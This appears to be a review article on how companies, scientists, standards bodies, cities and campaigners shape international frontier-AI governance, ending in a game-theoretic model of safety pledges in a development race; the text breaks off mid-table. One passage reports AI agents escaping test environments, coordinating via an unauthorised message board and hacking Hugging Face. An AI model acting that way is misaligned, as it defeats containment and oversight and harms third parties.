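# Non-national actors in the international governance of frontier AI

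## The actors, their kinds of leverage, and the powers of governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China, but the models' uses and accidents cross borders. International governance of frontier AI covers the treaties, standards, pledges and informal contacts meant to manage these cross-border effects. National governments hold the strongest formal powers, but companies, standards bodies, cities, US states, scientists, foundations and campaign groups also take part, with very different means of influence.

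The term "frontier" originally had a narrower meaning. A group of academics, think-tank researchers and industry staff introduced it in a July 2023 white paper. Some of them later explained in Lawfare, a law and security publication, that they meant highly capable models whose capacities could severely threaten public safety and global security, for example by helping people acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. Defining the term by capability alone is more workable, because people still disagree about how dangerous any given model is.

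### Who the non-national actors are

A non-national actor is any participant in international governance that is not a national government or a body made up of national governments. This definition groups the United Nations and the European Union with national governments. Political scientists more often use the term "non-state actor", as *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) does when it describes regulation beyond the nation-state. That term fits badly when the actors include cities and US states, which are governments but not national ones, and some of which can make law. California's legislature was already working on bills about frontier models when one of its committees prepared *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing. Courts can enforce California's statutes against companies, just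 as they can enforce federal ones.

Companies are the most influential of these actors. The London policy institute Chatham House describes a chain in which firms such as Google and OpenAI build the models, Nvidia and TSMC supply the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide the cloud infrastructure. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. By comparison, the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, and the UK gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. These figures somewhat overstate the companies' advantage, since inspecting a model costs far less than building the data centres that run it, but they do explain why regulators struggle to match the companies' equipment and staff.

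Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write technical or management rules, usually by consensus and for voluntary use. Consensus has become harder to reach. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, blamed a more fragmented world in an interview for *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

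Scientists and evaluators study the models and report what they find. Some sit on official panels, and others test models for a company or a government. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who, unlike a visiting tester, has continuing, employee-like access to an AI company and uses it to check the company's safety practices.

Foundations fund much of the activity around governance and host some of it, while campaign groups try to influence opinion. The actors' roles overlap. For example, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the think tank The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for agreed limits on AI. Its signatories included an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

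### Five kinds of leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does. The simplest kind is control of a resource. A company that holds a model decides who may examine it, and Chatham House finds that regulators largely depend on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Firms that own computing power have the same kind of control over it. Local authorities have some leverage through land and electricity, which is why a group of cities could make a pact about data centres. Their leverage is weaker because a company refused in one place can often build in another, whereas a model that only one company holds is not available elsewhere.

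An organisation can write rules for a technology it doesn't own, but it needs others to follow them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, manages the system of domain names. A US agency originally appointed its board and mostly left it alone. The US government later ended this arrangement, and the board became accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, take this as proof that self-organised governance can last internationally. Kerry worked on the handover, first as an official and then as a lawyer. But ICANN got its position from a government that chose to give up control, and anyone who wants a working web address has to use the system. Frontier AI has no comparable registry, and Kerry and colleagues note that AI raises far broader questions of public policy.

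Information changes behaviour when people believe it, so verification belongs with information as a kind of leverage. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident from July, in which AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that the brief came out just as the General Assembly opened, shortly before the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The scientists could present the episode to diplomats in a form they would trust. But OpenAI had already disclosed the escape in July, and outsiders who can explain an incident well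 may still depend on a company to admit that it happened.

Convening is the power to choose who meets whom. On 5 February 2026 the United Nations Foundation, a charity separate from the UN, brought ambassadors, UN officials, company representatives and civil-society groups to its New York office to discuss the year's AI diplomacy (summarised in its *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*, 2026). Such a host can practise bridge-building, which means keeping contact, building shared understanding and carrying proposals between parties that do not negotiate directly. A convener can also exclude people. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission whose members included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It included no academics or civil-society groups, and critics protested in an open letter that Stokel-Walker describes.

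Any actor can try to persuade governments, but success is not guaranteed. On 23 September 2026 the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, addressed the Security Council together with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for warning of vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed starting with agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). At the same meeting, the US delegate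 rejected the idea of new global structures.

### What only national governments have

The first power of governments is to make treaties. In 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, completed a binding framework convention on AI. Companies and campaigners can lobby over such a treaty and help draft it, but they cannot become parties to it.

Governments also control exports, a power that companies and cities lack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China restricted shipments of rare earths in response to US tariffs, cutting supply to the United States and other countries. The United States had already limited exports of AI itself under the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which, in the words of White House adviser Michael Kratsios, put partners such as India in a "second tier". Telegraph India's *We reject global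 AI governance* reports that Kratsios praised President Trump's repeal of the framework.

By controlling access to its market, a government can influence companies that have no office in its jurisdiction. Any developer that wants European customers has to comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU once hoped that other countries would also copy its rules, but Chatham House judges that this "Brussels effect" has yet to appear in AI. US states can set conditions for sales within their borders too, but Congress can take that power away.

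The last power is coercion, through fines, seizures, arrests and prison. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, argues that governments neglect this power while they talk about new institutions. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he thinks the EU and the US government could hold leading developers to account now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against hacking. He argues that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the recklessness. US states also have courts and police, so final authority, rather than coercion itself, sets national governments apart.

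| Actor | Main lever | What a national government can do to override it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Control of models, and of what outsiders learn about them | Require testing or disclosure by law, block a release, prosecute |
| Chip and cloud companies | Control of computing power | Impose export controls or licences, build public capacity |
| Standards bodies | Rule-writing | Put a different rule into law, or leave the standard unused |
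| US states | Rule-writing, by statute | Preempt the statute through federal law |
| Cities | Control of land and permits, sometimes of electricity | Change planning law, or move decisions to a higher level |
| Scientists and evaluators | Information and verification | Run its own tests, classify findings, restrict access |
| Foundations and other hosts | Convening | Keep its officials away, refuse visas |
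| Campaign groups | Persuasion | Disregard the campaign |

Some of these overrides are much harder to use than others. A minister can simply disregard a petition, whereas preemption, the overriding of state or local law by national law, generally needs a statute and therefore a majority in Congress. President Trump has sought to stop individual states from regulating AI, and the political effort this takes indicates how much leverage the states' lawmaking gives them. A government's power also depends on where the company is based. The United States can give orders to OpenAI, while the Netherlands can keep an OpenAI product off the Dutch market but has no practical way to make the company train its next model differently. Most of the world's governments therefore have weaker powers than the right-hand column suggests.

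Even the strongest governments leave much of their power unused. Chatham House says they are short of computing resources, technical expertise, and legal authority to examine private models or compel disclosure. A legislature can grant legal authority by a vote, while expertise takes years to build. The institute also sees little appetite for treaties in the United States or China. The United States can regulate its own companies at home if it wants to, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training processes. Chatham House expects that durable governance, if it comes, will follow a crisis.

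### Duties, promises and private talks

A binding obligation is a duty that a court, regulator or treaty body can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the actor to make and that carries no set penalty for breaking it. One example is the White House accord, which leading US AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Soft law is the broader category of principles, standards and declarations that guide conduct without legal force. Tallberg and colleagues also include recommendations, resolutions and codes of conduct.

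These categories overlap in practice. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but describes ways to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Chatham House stresses that a non-binding code is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. That is a fair concern, though a company that drops the code must still comply with the Act.

No such law backs the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Its signatories are the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society signatories, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutdown of systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. BetaKit's *Government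 of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports CeSIA's complaint that the text is too weak.

Even the declaration's wording differs between published versions. The version on the French presidency's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. In the Canadian version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the same sentence lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Treaty lawyers would have settled on one authentic text before anyone signed. The signatories did promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight,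 but how much that promise is worth depends on whether the authorities write any standards.

Unofficial diplomacy, or Track 2, consists of talks between people from different countries who do not represent their governments. In Track 1.5, officials also attend, in a private capacity. Because participants do not speak for their governments, they can try out ideas that no ministry has approved, but they cannot commit anyone. Private meetings sometimes produce a public text, such as the Dumfries House Principles.

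### The intergovernmental setting

AI governance has no central institution comparable to the World Trade Organization in trade. Tallberg and colleagues call the arrangement a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping bodies with no clear hierarchy. They cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations and 154 from national authorities for 2015 to 2021. Kerry and colleagues defend this arrangement because separate efforts can adapt quickly and one can fail without bringing down the rest. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Altman have both called for a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

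Since 2023 governments have met at AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and then India. The British summit at Bletchley led to a network of national safety institutes, and the Seoul summit produced the Frontier Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges.

The summits are by invitation, but the UN wanted a forum for everybody. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Non-national actors could also send in written views beforehand, and organisers received more than 1,500 submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*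 (2026). Their presence matters because their priorities differed from those of governments. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator.

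A smaller group of governments moved faster. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty countries and the EU backed it at the start, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and others could still join. The leaders asked companies for transparent safety measures, mandatory testing before release, and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to consider a new international institution that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

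None of these demands is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call does not create an agency, define thresholds or set up a testing regime. When Stanciuc (2026) reviewed the signatories in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most of the companies the demands concern therefore answer to governments outside the group. Not all of the non-signatories were hostile to the call. France convened the Security Council meeting two days later, and the United Kingdom plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

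MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the Council the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He accepted international dialogue and cooperation on sharing best practices, but wanted each country to legislate for its own people. By contrast, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

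The United States objects to a supranational body, but not to every agreement with a rival. After Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House that same week, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The channel resembles the incident reporting that Altman and Bengio had asked for, on a much smaller scale. On 20 September, three days before the Council met, senior officials from both countries had already pledged further talks on AI safety, so the speeches there did not start the process. The executives' public warnings earlier in the month may have helped. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

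## Theories of how actors without state power influence international rules

The scientists and executives who addressed the Security Council in September 2026 had no vote there and could not sign anything for a country. Political scientists suggest that such people can still change international rules through a recognised right to make them, the backing of a public body, expertise or moral argument. Each explanation leads to different expectations about AI.

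### Private authority

A private body has authority, as distinct from power, when others follow its rules because they accept its right to make them. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal divide this authority by its source. Epistemic authority rests on a reputation for judging evidence well, market authority on economic weight, and moral authority on a mission that most people think is good. OpenAI has epistemic authority because its research papers inform regulators, and market authority because of its commercial position. A campaign group such as AlgorithmWatch relies on moral authority.

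Governments can delegate authority by giving a private body a task on terms they set, and they can take the task back. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Private bodies can also claim authority by publishing rules and hoping that others adopt them. Accountants' associations from ten countries did this when they set up the International Accounting Standards Board. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) reports that more than a hundred countries had adopted the board's rules for company accounts by 2010.

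AI companies have so far mostly claimed authority for themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private firms exercise public authority in practice, since they set and enforce rules on speech and opportunity that no public has authorised. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI chief executives, adds that the capacity to build the technology brings the authority to define what it means. This authority gives the executives a large say in public debate but does not oblige their rivals to do anything.

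Authority that a government delegates can be expected to reach only as far as that government's power. When an actor claims authority for itself, its rules can be expected to spread if adopters benefit from sharing them, as companies with foreign investors benefit from accounts that those investors can read. In AI, common formats for test results or secure ways to report software flaws could spread for this reason. A rule that makes developers wait before releasing a model probably would not, because any developer that ignored it would gain a lead over the others.

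### Orchestration

In orchestration, a public body steers private ones without commanding them. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed the idea in a 2010 article on international organisations. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) lists that article among its sources on building institutions for AI.

The public body, or orchestrator, looks for a private organisation that already shares its goal and has some influence over the companies whose behaviour it wants to change. It offers this intermediary money, information, a place to meet or a public endorsement. The intermediary uses this support to write rules for the companies or monitor them. Unlike a government that delegates a task, the orchestrator cannot give orders, and if the two disagree, it can only withdraw its support. Daugirdas cites the political scientist Walter Mattli, who observes that a formal endorsement from an intergovernmental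 organisation can greatly increase a private rule-maker's legitimacy, and that the organisation can later revoke it.

The Paris Call is a natural candidate for orchestration because it has no clear means of enforcement. Its signatory governments could endorse and fund an independent evaluator to check the companies' promises on testing. But the evaluator would need access to the models, which the companies control. Orchestration should therefore work best with developers that want the endorsement for commercial or political reasons, and have little effect on those that never signed.

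### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of experts whom governments recognise as authorities on a policy problem. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, writes that members of such a network share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal to which they apply their skills.

The process starts when governments are too uncertain to work out their own interests without help, as they were when they first heard of a threat to the ozone layer. Experts explain causes and likely consequences, which rules out some policies and suggests others. Officials then revise their view of what their country needs, and may persuade other governments. If members of the network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their ideas can persist long after the original request for advice.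 Governments often turn to experts only after a crisis. Some do so for political reasons, such as to justify a policy they already want or to have someone to blame if it fails.

Interest groups also give advice, but Haas argues that experts would withdraw from the debate if their causal beliefs proved wrong, while an interest group would carry on. This test is hard for scientists at AI companies to meet, because their employers have products to sell whatever the evidence shows.

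*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) argued that AI researchers largely fitted the description, because they had access to political and corporate leaders and were fairly clear about what they wanted. It also reported doubts about their unity on military AI, where they had not won an international ban. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that people in AI safety gained influence through close networks and shared jargon but risked becoming an intellectual monoculture.

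Some agreement among its members helps an epistemic community gain influence. Cross (2013) reviewed two decades of research on these communities in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. According to *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, her model holds that a community's influence depends mainly on its internal cohesion and less on its level of expertise. But complete agreement may be unnecessary. Adler (1992) found that the arms control experts of the Cold War were several factions with common rivals, yet the agreement limiting anti-ballistic missiles grew out of their ideas.

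The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, comes close to being the work of an epistemic community. It lists China, but not the United States, among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel. The report endorses no policy, so the panel lacks the common policy goal that Haas's definition requires. Not endorsing a policy probably makes it easier for governments with opposed policies to take part, but it leaves the political conclusions to others.

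Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. One case study in the same journal issue, on the economists behind the postwar Anglo-American settlement, suggested that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. If the same holds for AI, scientists should have more influence over how governments define an incident than over whether they slow development. The UN panel's brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents offers a test. If the brief led officials to change their positions in ways that OpenAI's earlier disclosure had not, that would be evidence of the panel's influence. Researchers could also compare countries where AI experts are active with countries where they are not, as Haas's contributors did for experts in other fields.

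### Norm entrepreneurs and advocacy networks

Campaigners who rely on moral argument try to change what governments regard as acceptable. A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, and norm entrepreneurs are people who campaign for a new one. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages. First, entrepreneurs persuade a few governments, usually by working through an organisation that gives them information and access to the media and officials. Many norms never get past this stage. Once enough governments have accepted a norm, others imitate them, partly because of pressure to conform and partly for their own standing. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

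Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure. From this and other cases, such as the campaign against landmines, Finnemore and Sikkink infer that states rarely begin imitating each other in large numbers until a third of all states have accepted a norm. They also stress the importance of "critical states", without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

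The tipping threshold of a third of states would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models started with only twenty countries and the EU, without the United States and China, the two most obvious critical states. On this theory, the norm is still at the stage of persuasion. But the threshold is only a rule of thumb. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has yet explained why norms tip when they do, and a theory that can identify the tipping point only in hindsight is hard to refute.

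How governments explain their actions is a better early sign that a norm has taken hold. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the need violators feel to justify themselves as evidence that a norm exists. At the Security Council, Kratsios rejected global control of AI and presented the refusal as the right policy, without pleading special circumstances.

AI researchers have also tried to build norms within their own field. Several published an open letter against GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that they said they spoke out because the community lacked norms on responsible development and release.

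Campaigners who cannot persuade their own government can also seek pressure on it from abroad. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied transnational advocacy networks, called this the boomerang pattern. A domestic group passes information to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the group's government. This works only if the foreign government has something its target wants. American campaigners who seek help in Europe would therefore be more likely to influence a company, which needs European customers, than to influence the White House.

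### The case for private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving private bodies much of the work of regulation. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators. Developers could opt in to one of them, meet its safety and security standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) over customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators.

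Ball expects private regulators to adopt new technology faster than government agencies, and to attract philanthropic money where Congress often provides too little. He also thinks companies would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already arranges some sharing of this kind. Ball sees no current path to a global governance system. He recommends that the United States build a domestic system that other countries can import, and argues that private organisations will make this easier because they operate across borders more readily than governments.

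Most of these reasons compare a private regulator with an American agency. The point about trust applies best to other countries, since a foreign developer may well fear a US agency more than a private auditor. But the plan's main incentive is protection from lawsuits, which American law can provide only in American courts. A French court would have no duty to follow that law. Other legislatures would have to license the same private regulators themselves. Ball calls the government commission the source of all the private bodies' authority, so his proposal is a case of delegation, with the state still in charge.

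The stronger claim about borders is right only if developers would seek certificates even in countries that offer no legal protection in return, or if several governments would accept one private body's certificates before agreeing on anything among themselves. Something like the second happened in accounting, which is the best precedent for Ball's position.

### Gatekeepers and the shadow of hierarchy

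Daugirdas argues that private actors take part in global governance only when states allow it, and that states can reverse that decision. The share of international organisations that gave private actors some form of access rose from 56 per cent in 1990 to more than 90 per cent two decades later. But large groups of states remain sceptical of private actors' involvement. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), and nearly all of its contribution went to projects that the foundation had chosen. Developing countries led the effort to adopt rules on how the WHO deals with non-state actors.

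Authoritarian governments also worry that access to international organisations lets domestic opponents find allies abroad, as in the boomerang pattern. They object less to companies, but companies can still be vulnerable. In 2021 a Chinese crackdown on digital platforms reduced the value of the country's technology firms by a trillion dollars. Democracies also reassert their authority. As more countries gave legal force to the accounting board's standards, critics complained that it had no noncommercial members, and it eventually acquired a state-controlled Monitoring Board. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the department objected to the company's limits on how its AI could be used.

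States can also influence private rules without excluding anyone. In the "shadow of hierarchy", private actors bargain with one another and with officials while a state keeps the power to intervene. Companies regulate themselves because they expect legislation if they do not, and they choose terms they hope will satisfy legislators. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the idea from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and applies it to international forums on AI. Companies and campaigners may take part alongside diplomats in these forums, but states have the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and how commitments take effect.

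If the threat of legislation drives companies' promises, those promises should become firmer when legislation looks likely and weaker when the threat recedes. Promises that held up long after the threat had gone would count against the theory. Chatham House says many governments lack the expertise to write a workable law, and a threat to legislate from such a government is weak. Self-regulation may therefore be poorest in the fields where governments most need companies' help.

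The gatekeeper argument is harder to test, because almost any change in companies' influence can be attributed to states allowing or restricting it. Evidence against the argument would have to come from cases in which a government tried to exclude a private actor and failed, or gave up because of the cost. Even a clear shift to private control could reflect either a loss of state authority or a state's own strategy. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) sets out the political economist Susan Strange's view that authority has drifted from states to other institutions, but also describes how the United States chose to privatise the internet to increase its own international power.

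Daugirdas's examples are also limited because they come from international organisations, and much of what matters in frontier AI never reaches such organisations. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on a book by Matthijs Maas, points out that a few private companies largely decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Companies may also move to more permissive jurisdictions.

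In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) take a middle position, expecting governments and companies to both cooperate and compete without companies replacing states. Governments that want "sovereign" AI, under national control, often have to build it with components from private companies. India has declared sovereign AI a goal, and Nvidia presents its chips as essential to it. A French government commission conceded in 2024 that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched". The middle position fits the evidence better than either side of the dispute because a government's power over a company depends heavily on where the company is based.

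### Legitimacy

A company might influence global rules without any right to do so. Erman and Furendal start from the principle that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have an equal say in it, directly or indirectly. Anyone who decides on others' behalf therefore needs authorisation. Voters give it directly to the European Parliament, while elected governments pass it on to the European Commission. Nobody has authorised technology companies either way, so they represent only themselves in negotiations.

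Erman and Furendal distinguish "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as accountability and transparency, from "democratic agents", which make decisions with the public's authorisation. Companies can be agents of democracy if their commitments are more than a way to win customers' trust, but this cannot make them democratic agents. The same standard applies to campaign groups. Furendal argues in *Non-State Actors and the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that groups with moral authority do not make governance democratic merely by pursuing good ends.

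The best reply is that many governments in the negotiations also lack a democratic mandate. Daugirdas cites the V-Dem Institute, which counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024. By Erman and Furendal's test, an autocracy has no more authorisation from its people than a company has. When few of the negotiators represent the people affected, it matters a great deal whether they publish test results, accept outside checks and listen to critics. Tallberg and colleagues, who include Erman and Furendal, count accountability and responsiveness among the outcomes that show how democratic governance is.

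States can also give these actors influence by delegating authority to them. The Red Cross gained a mandate through a treaty, and under Ball's plan a legislature could authorise private regulators. But Erman and Furendal expect delegation to favour civil-society groups, and possibly expert bodies, over companies, and Ball also wants the private regulators to be independent of industry. A mandate from American voters would also leave out people in Kenya or Brazil who are affected by the same models.

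These replies show that companies can improve a flawed process, which Erman and Furendal already grant, but not that companies can claim to represent anyone. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends co-regulation, in which public law constrains the companies' rulebooks and the people affected can contest them. This would make these rules more legitimate without treating the companies as representatives.

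### What theory can and cannot settle

Tallberg and colleagues suggest four questions for research on non-state actors: what they want, whether institutions give them access, whether they use it, and whether they influence the resulting rules. Theory is a fair guide to access and participation. Democratic governments tend to favour access, and earlier research found that participation depends largely on an organisation's money and its home country's political regime. If that holds for AI, the big American developers should take part in every forum and small campaign groups from poor countries only rarely. Researchers can check this against attendance lists.

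Interests are harder to establish. Altman's call for common standards is consistent with concern about safety, a wish to head off stricter laws, and the hope of burdening smaller rivals, and theory cannot identify his motive from the speech. OpenAI's response to rules that cost it money is better evidence.

Influence is hard to measure, and Daugirdas concedes that private actors' presence is easier to demonstrate than their impact. Some organisations may take part mainly to expand their own resources. When a government adopts a rule that scientists proposed, the scientists may have persuaded it, or it may have already wanted the rule and welcomed their support. To tell the difference, researchers need a record of what officials thought before they met the scientists, and private meetings seldom leave one. The theories also provide no numerical estimates of how likely a law must be before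 companies regulate themselves, or how much a safety pledge can cost before a company racing its competitors abandons it.

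## Models and laboratory experiments on safety pledges in a race

To study when safety pledges survive competition, game theorists have built simple models in which developers race for a prize, and economists have paid volunteers to play similar games. These methods leave out most of the complexity of real companies, but they let researchers change one condition at a time, such as the penalty for breaking a promise, which isn't possible with companies like OpenAI and Google.

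### A race between two developers

A group around The Anh Han of Teesside University developed one such model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) set out the basic race, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added pledges to it.

Two developers each have to complete W steps of work. The first to finish wins a prize B, such as the profits from dominating a market, and they split it if they finish together. In every round a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves the developer forward one step, while unsafe work has no such cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. In each round the two also share a smaller benefit b, in proportion to their speed, from products they sell along the way. Unsafe work risks a disaster that wipes out all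 the developer's gains. For a developer that never works safely, the probability of this disaster is p_r.

The table gives the average payoff per round. An unsafe developer finishes in only W/s rounds, so s multiplies its prize. The last column uses values from Han and colleagues' examples (s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, W = 100 and B = 10,000) and assumes a one-half chance of disaster.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's average payoff per round | Value if p_r = 0.5 |
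|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 76.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/2W + b/2) | 38.5 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 51 if both are safe and 38.5 if both are unsafe, so both do better if both are safe. But each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. An unsafe developer earns 76.2 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 38.5 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

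The dilemma arises only at some levels of risk. Because the prize B is much larger than the other sums, the limits of this range depend almost entirely on s. Two safe developers share B over W rounds. Two unsafe developers share it over W/s rounds, but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. The pair therefore does better by being safe when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, that is, when p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

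To work out what developers would choose, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe conduct spreads more readily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Across the two kinds of rival, a safe developer's prizes add up to B/2W and an unsafe developer's to (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W. The safe developer's total is larger when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

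If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds for the probability of disaster are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety without outside pressure. Below 0.33, they choose speed, and by Han and colleagues' accounting both are better off. The range between the thresholds is the conflict zone, where both would be better off choosing safety but imitation leads them to choose speed.

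Developers' reason to cheat changes as the risk rises. At a risk of 0.5, a developer gains by betraying a rival it fully trusts. At 0.7, with the same payoffs, a developer facing a safe rival earns about 46 by being unsafe and 51 by staying safe, so it has no reason to cheat unless it fears that the rival will. This change happens at a risk of about 0.67, or 1 − 1/(2s). Above that level, reassurance alone could be enough to prevent cheating, and bridge-building and private talks have their best chance in the model. Below it, developers are still tempted to cheat even if they understand each other better.

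More teams make the problem worse. With five instead of two, the conflict zone stretches from 0.33 to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

In many repeated games, players sustain cooperation by copying the opponent's last move, but this fails in a short race because one unsafe round gives the rival a lead that the copier never makes up. Detection also has little effect in a short race. Han and colleagues included a chance that outsiders discover unsafe work, in which case the developer loses b, its income for that round. Since b is tiny next to the prize, this barely changes what developers do. Bad publicity that costs a company some sales but leaves it in the lead would deter it just as weakly. In a long race, where the prize is remote and everyday income matters more, both copying and detection restrain unsafe work, and developers may even be more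 cautious than is good for them.

### Adding a pledge

In the 2021 version, each developer can pledge before the race to work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that declines can work unsafely without penalty, but one that pledges and then works unsafely may be slowed down as punishment. Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | Conduct in the race |
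|---|---|---|
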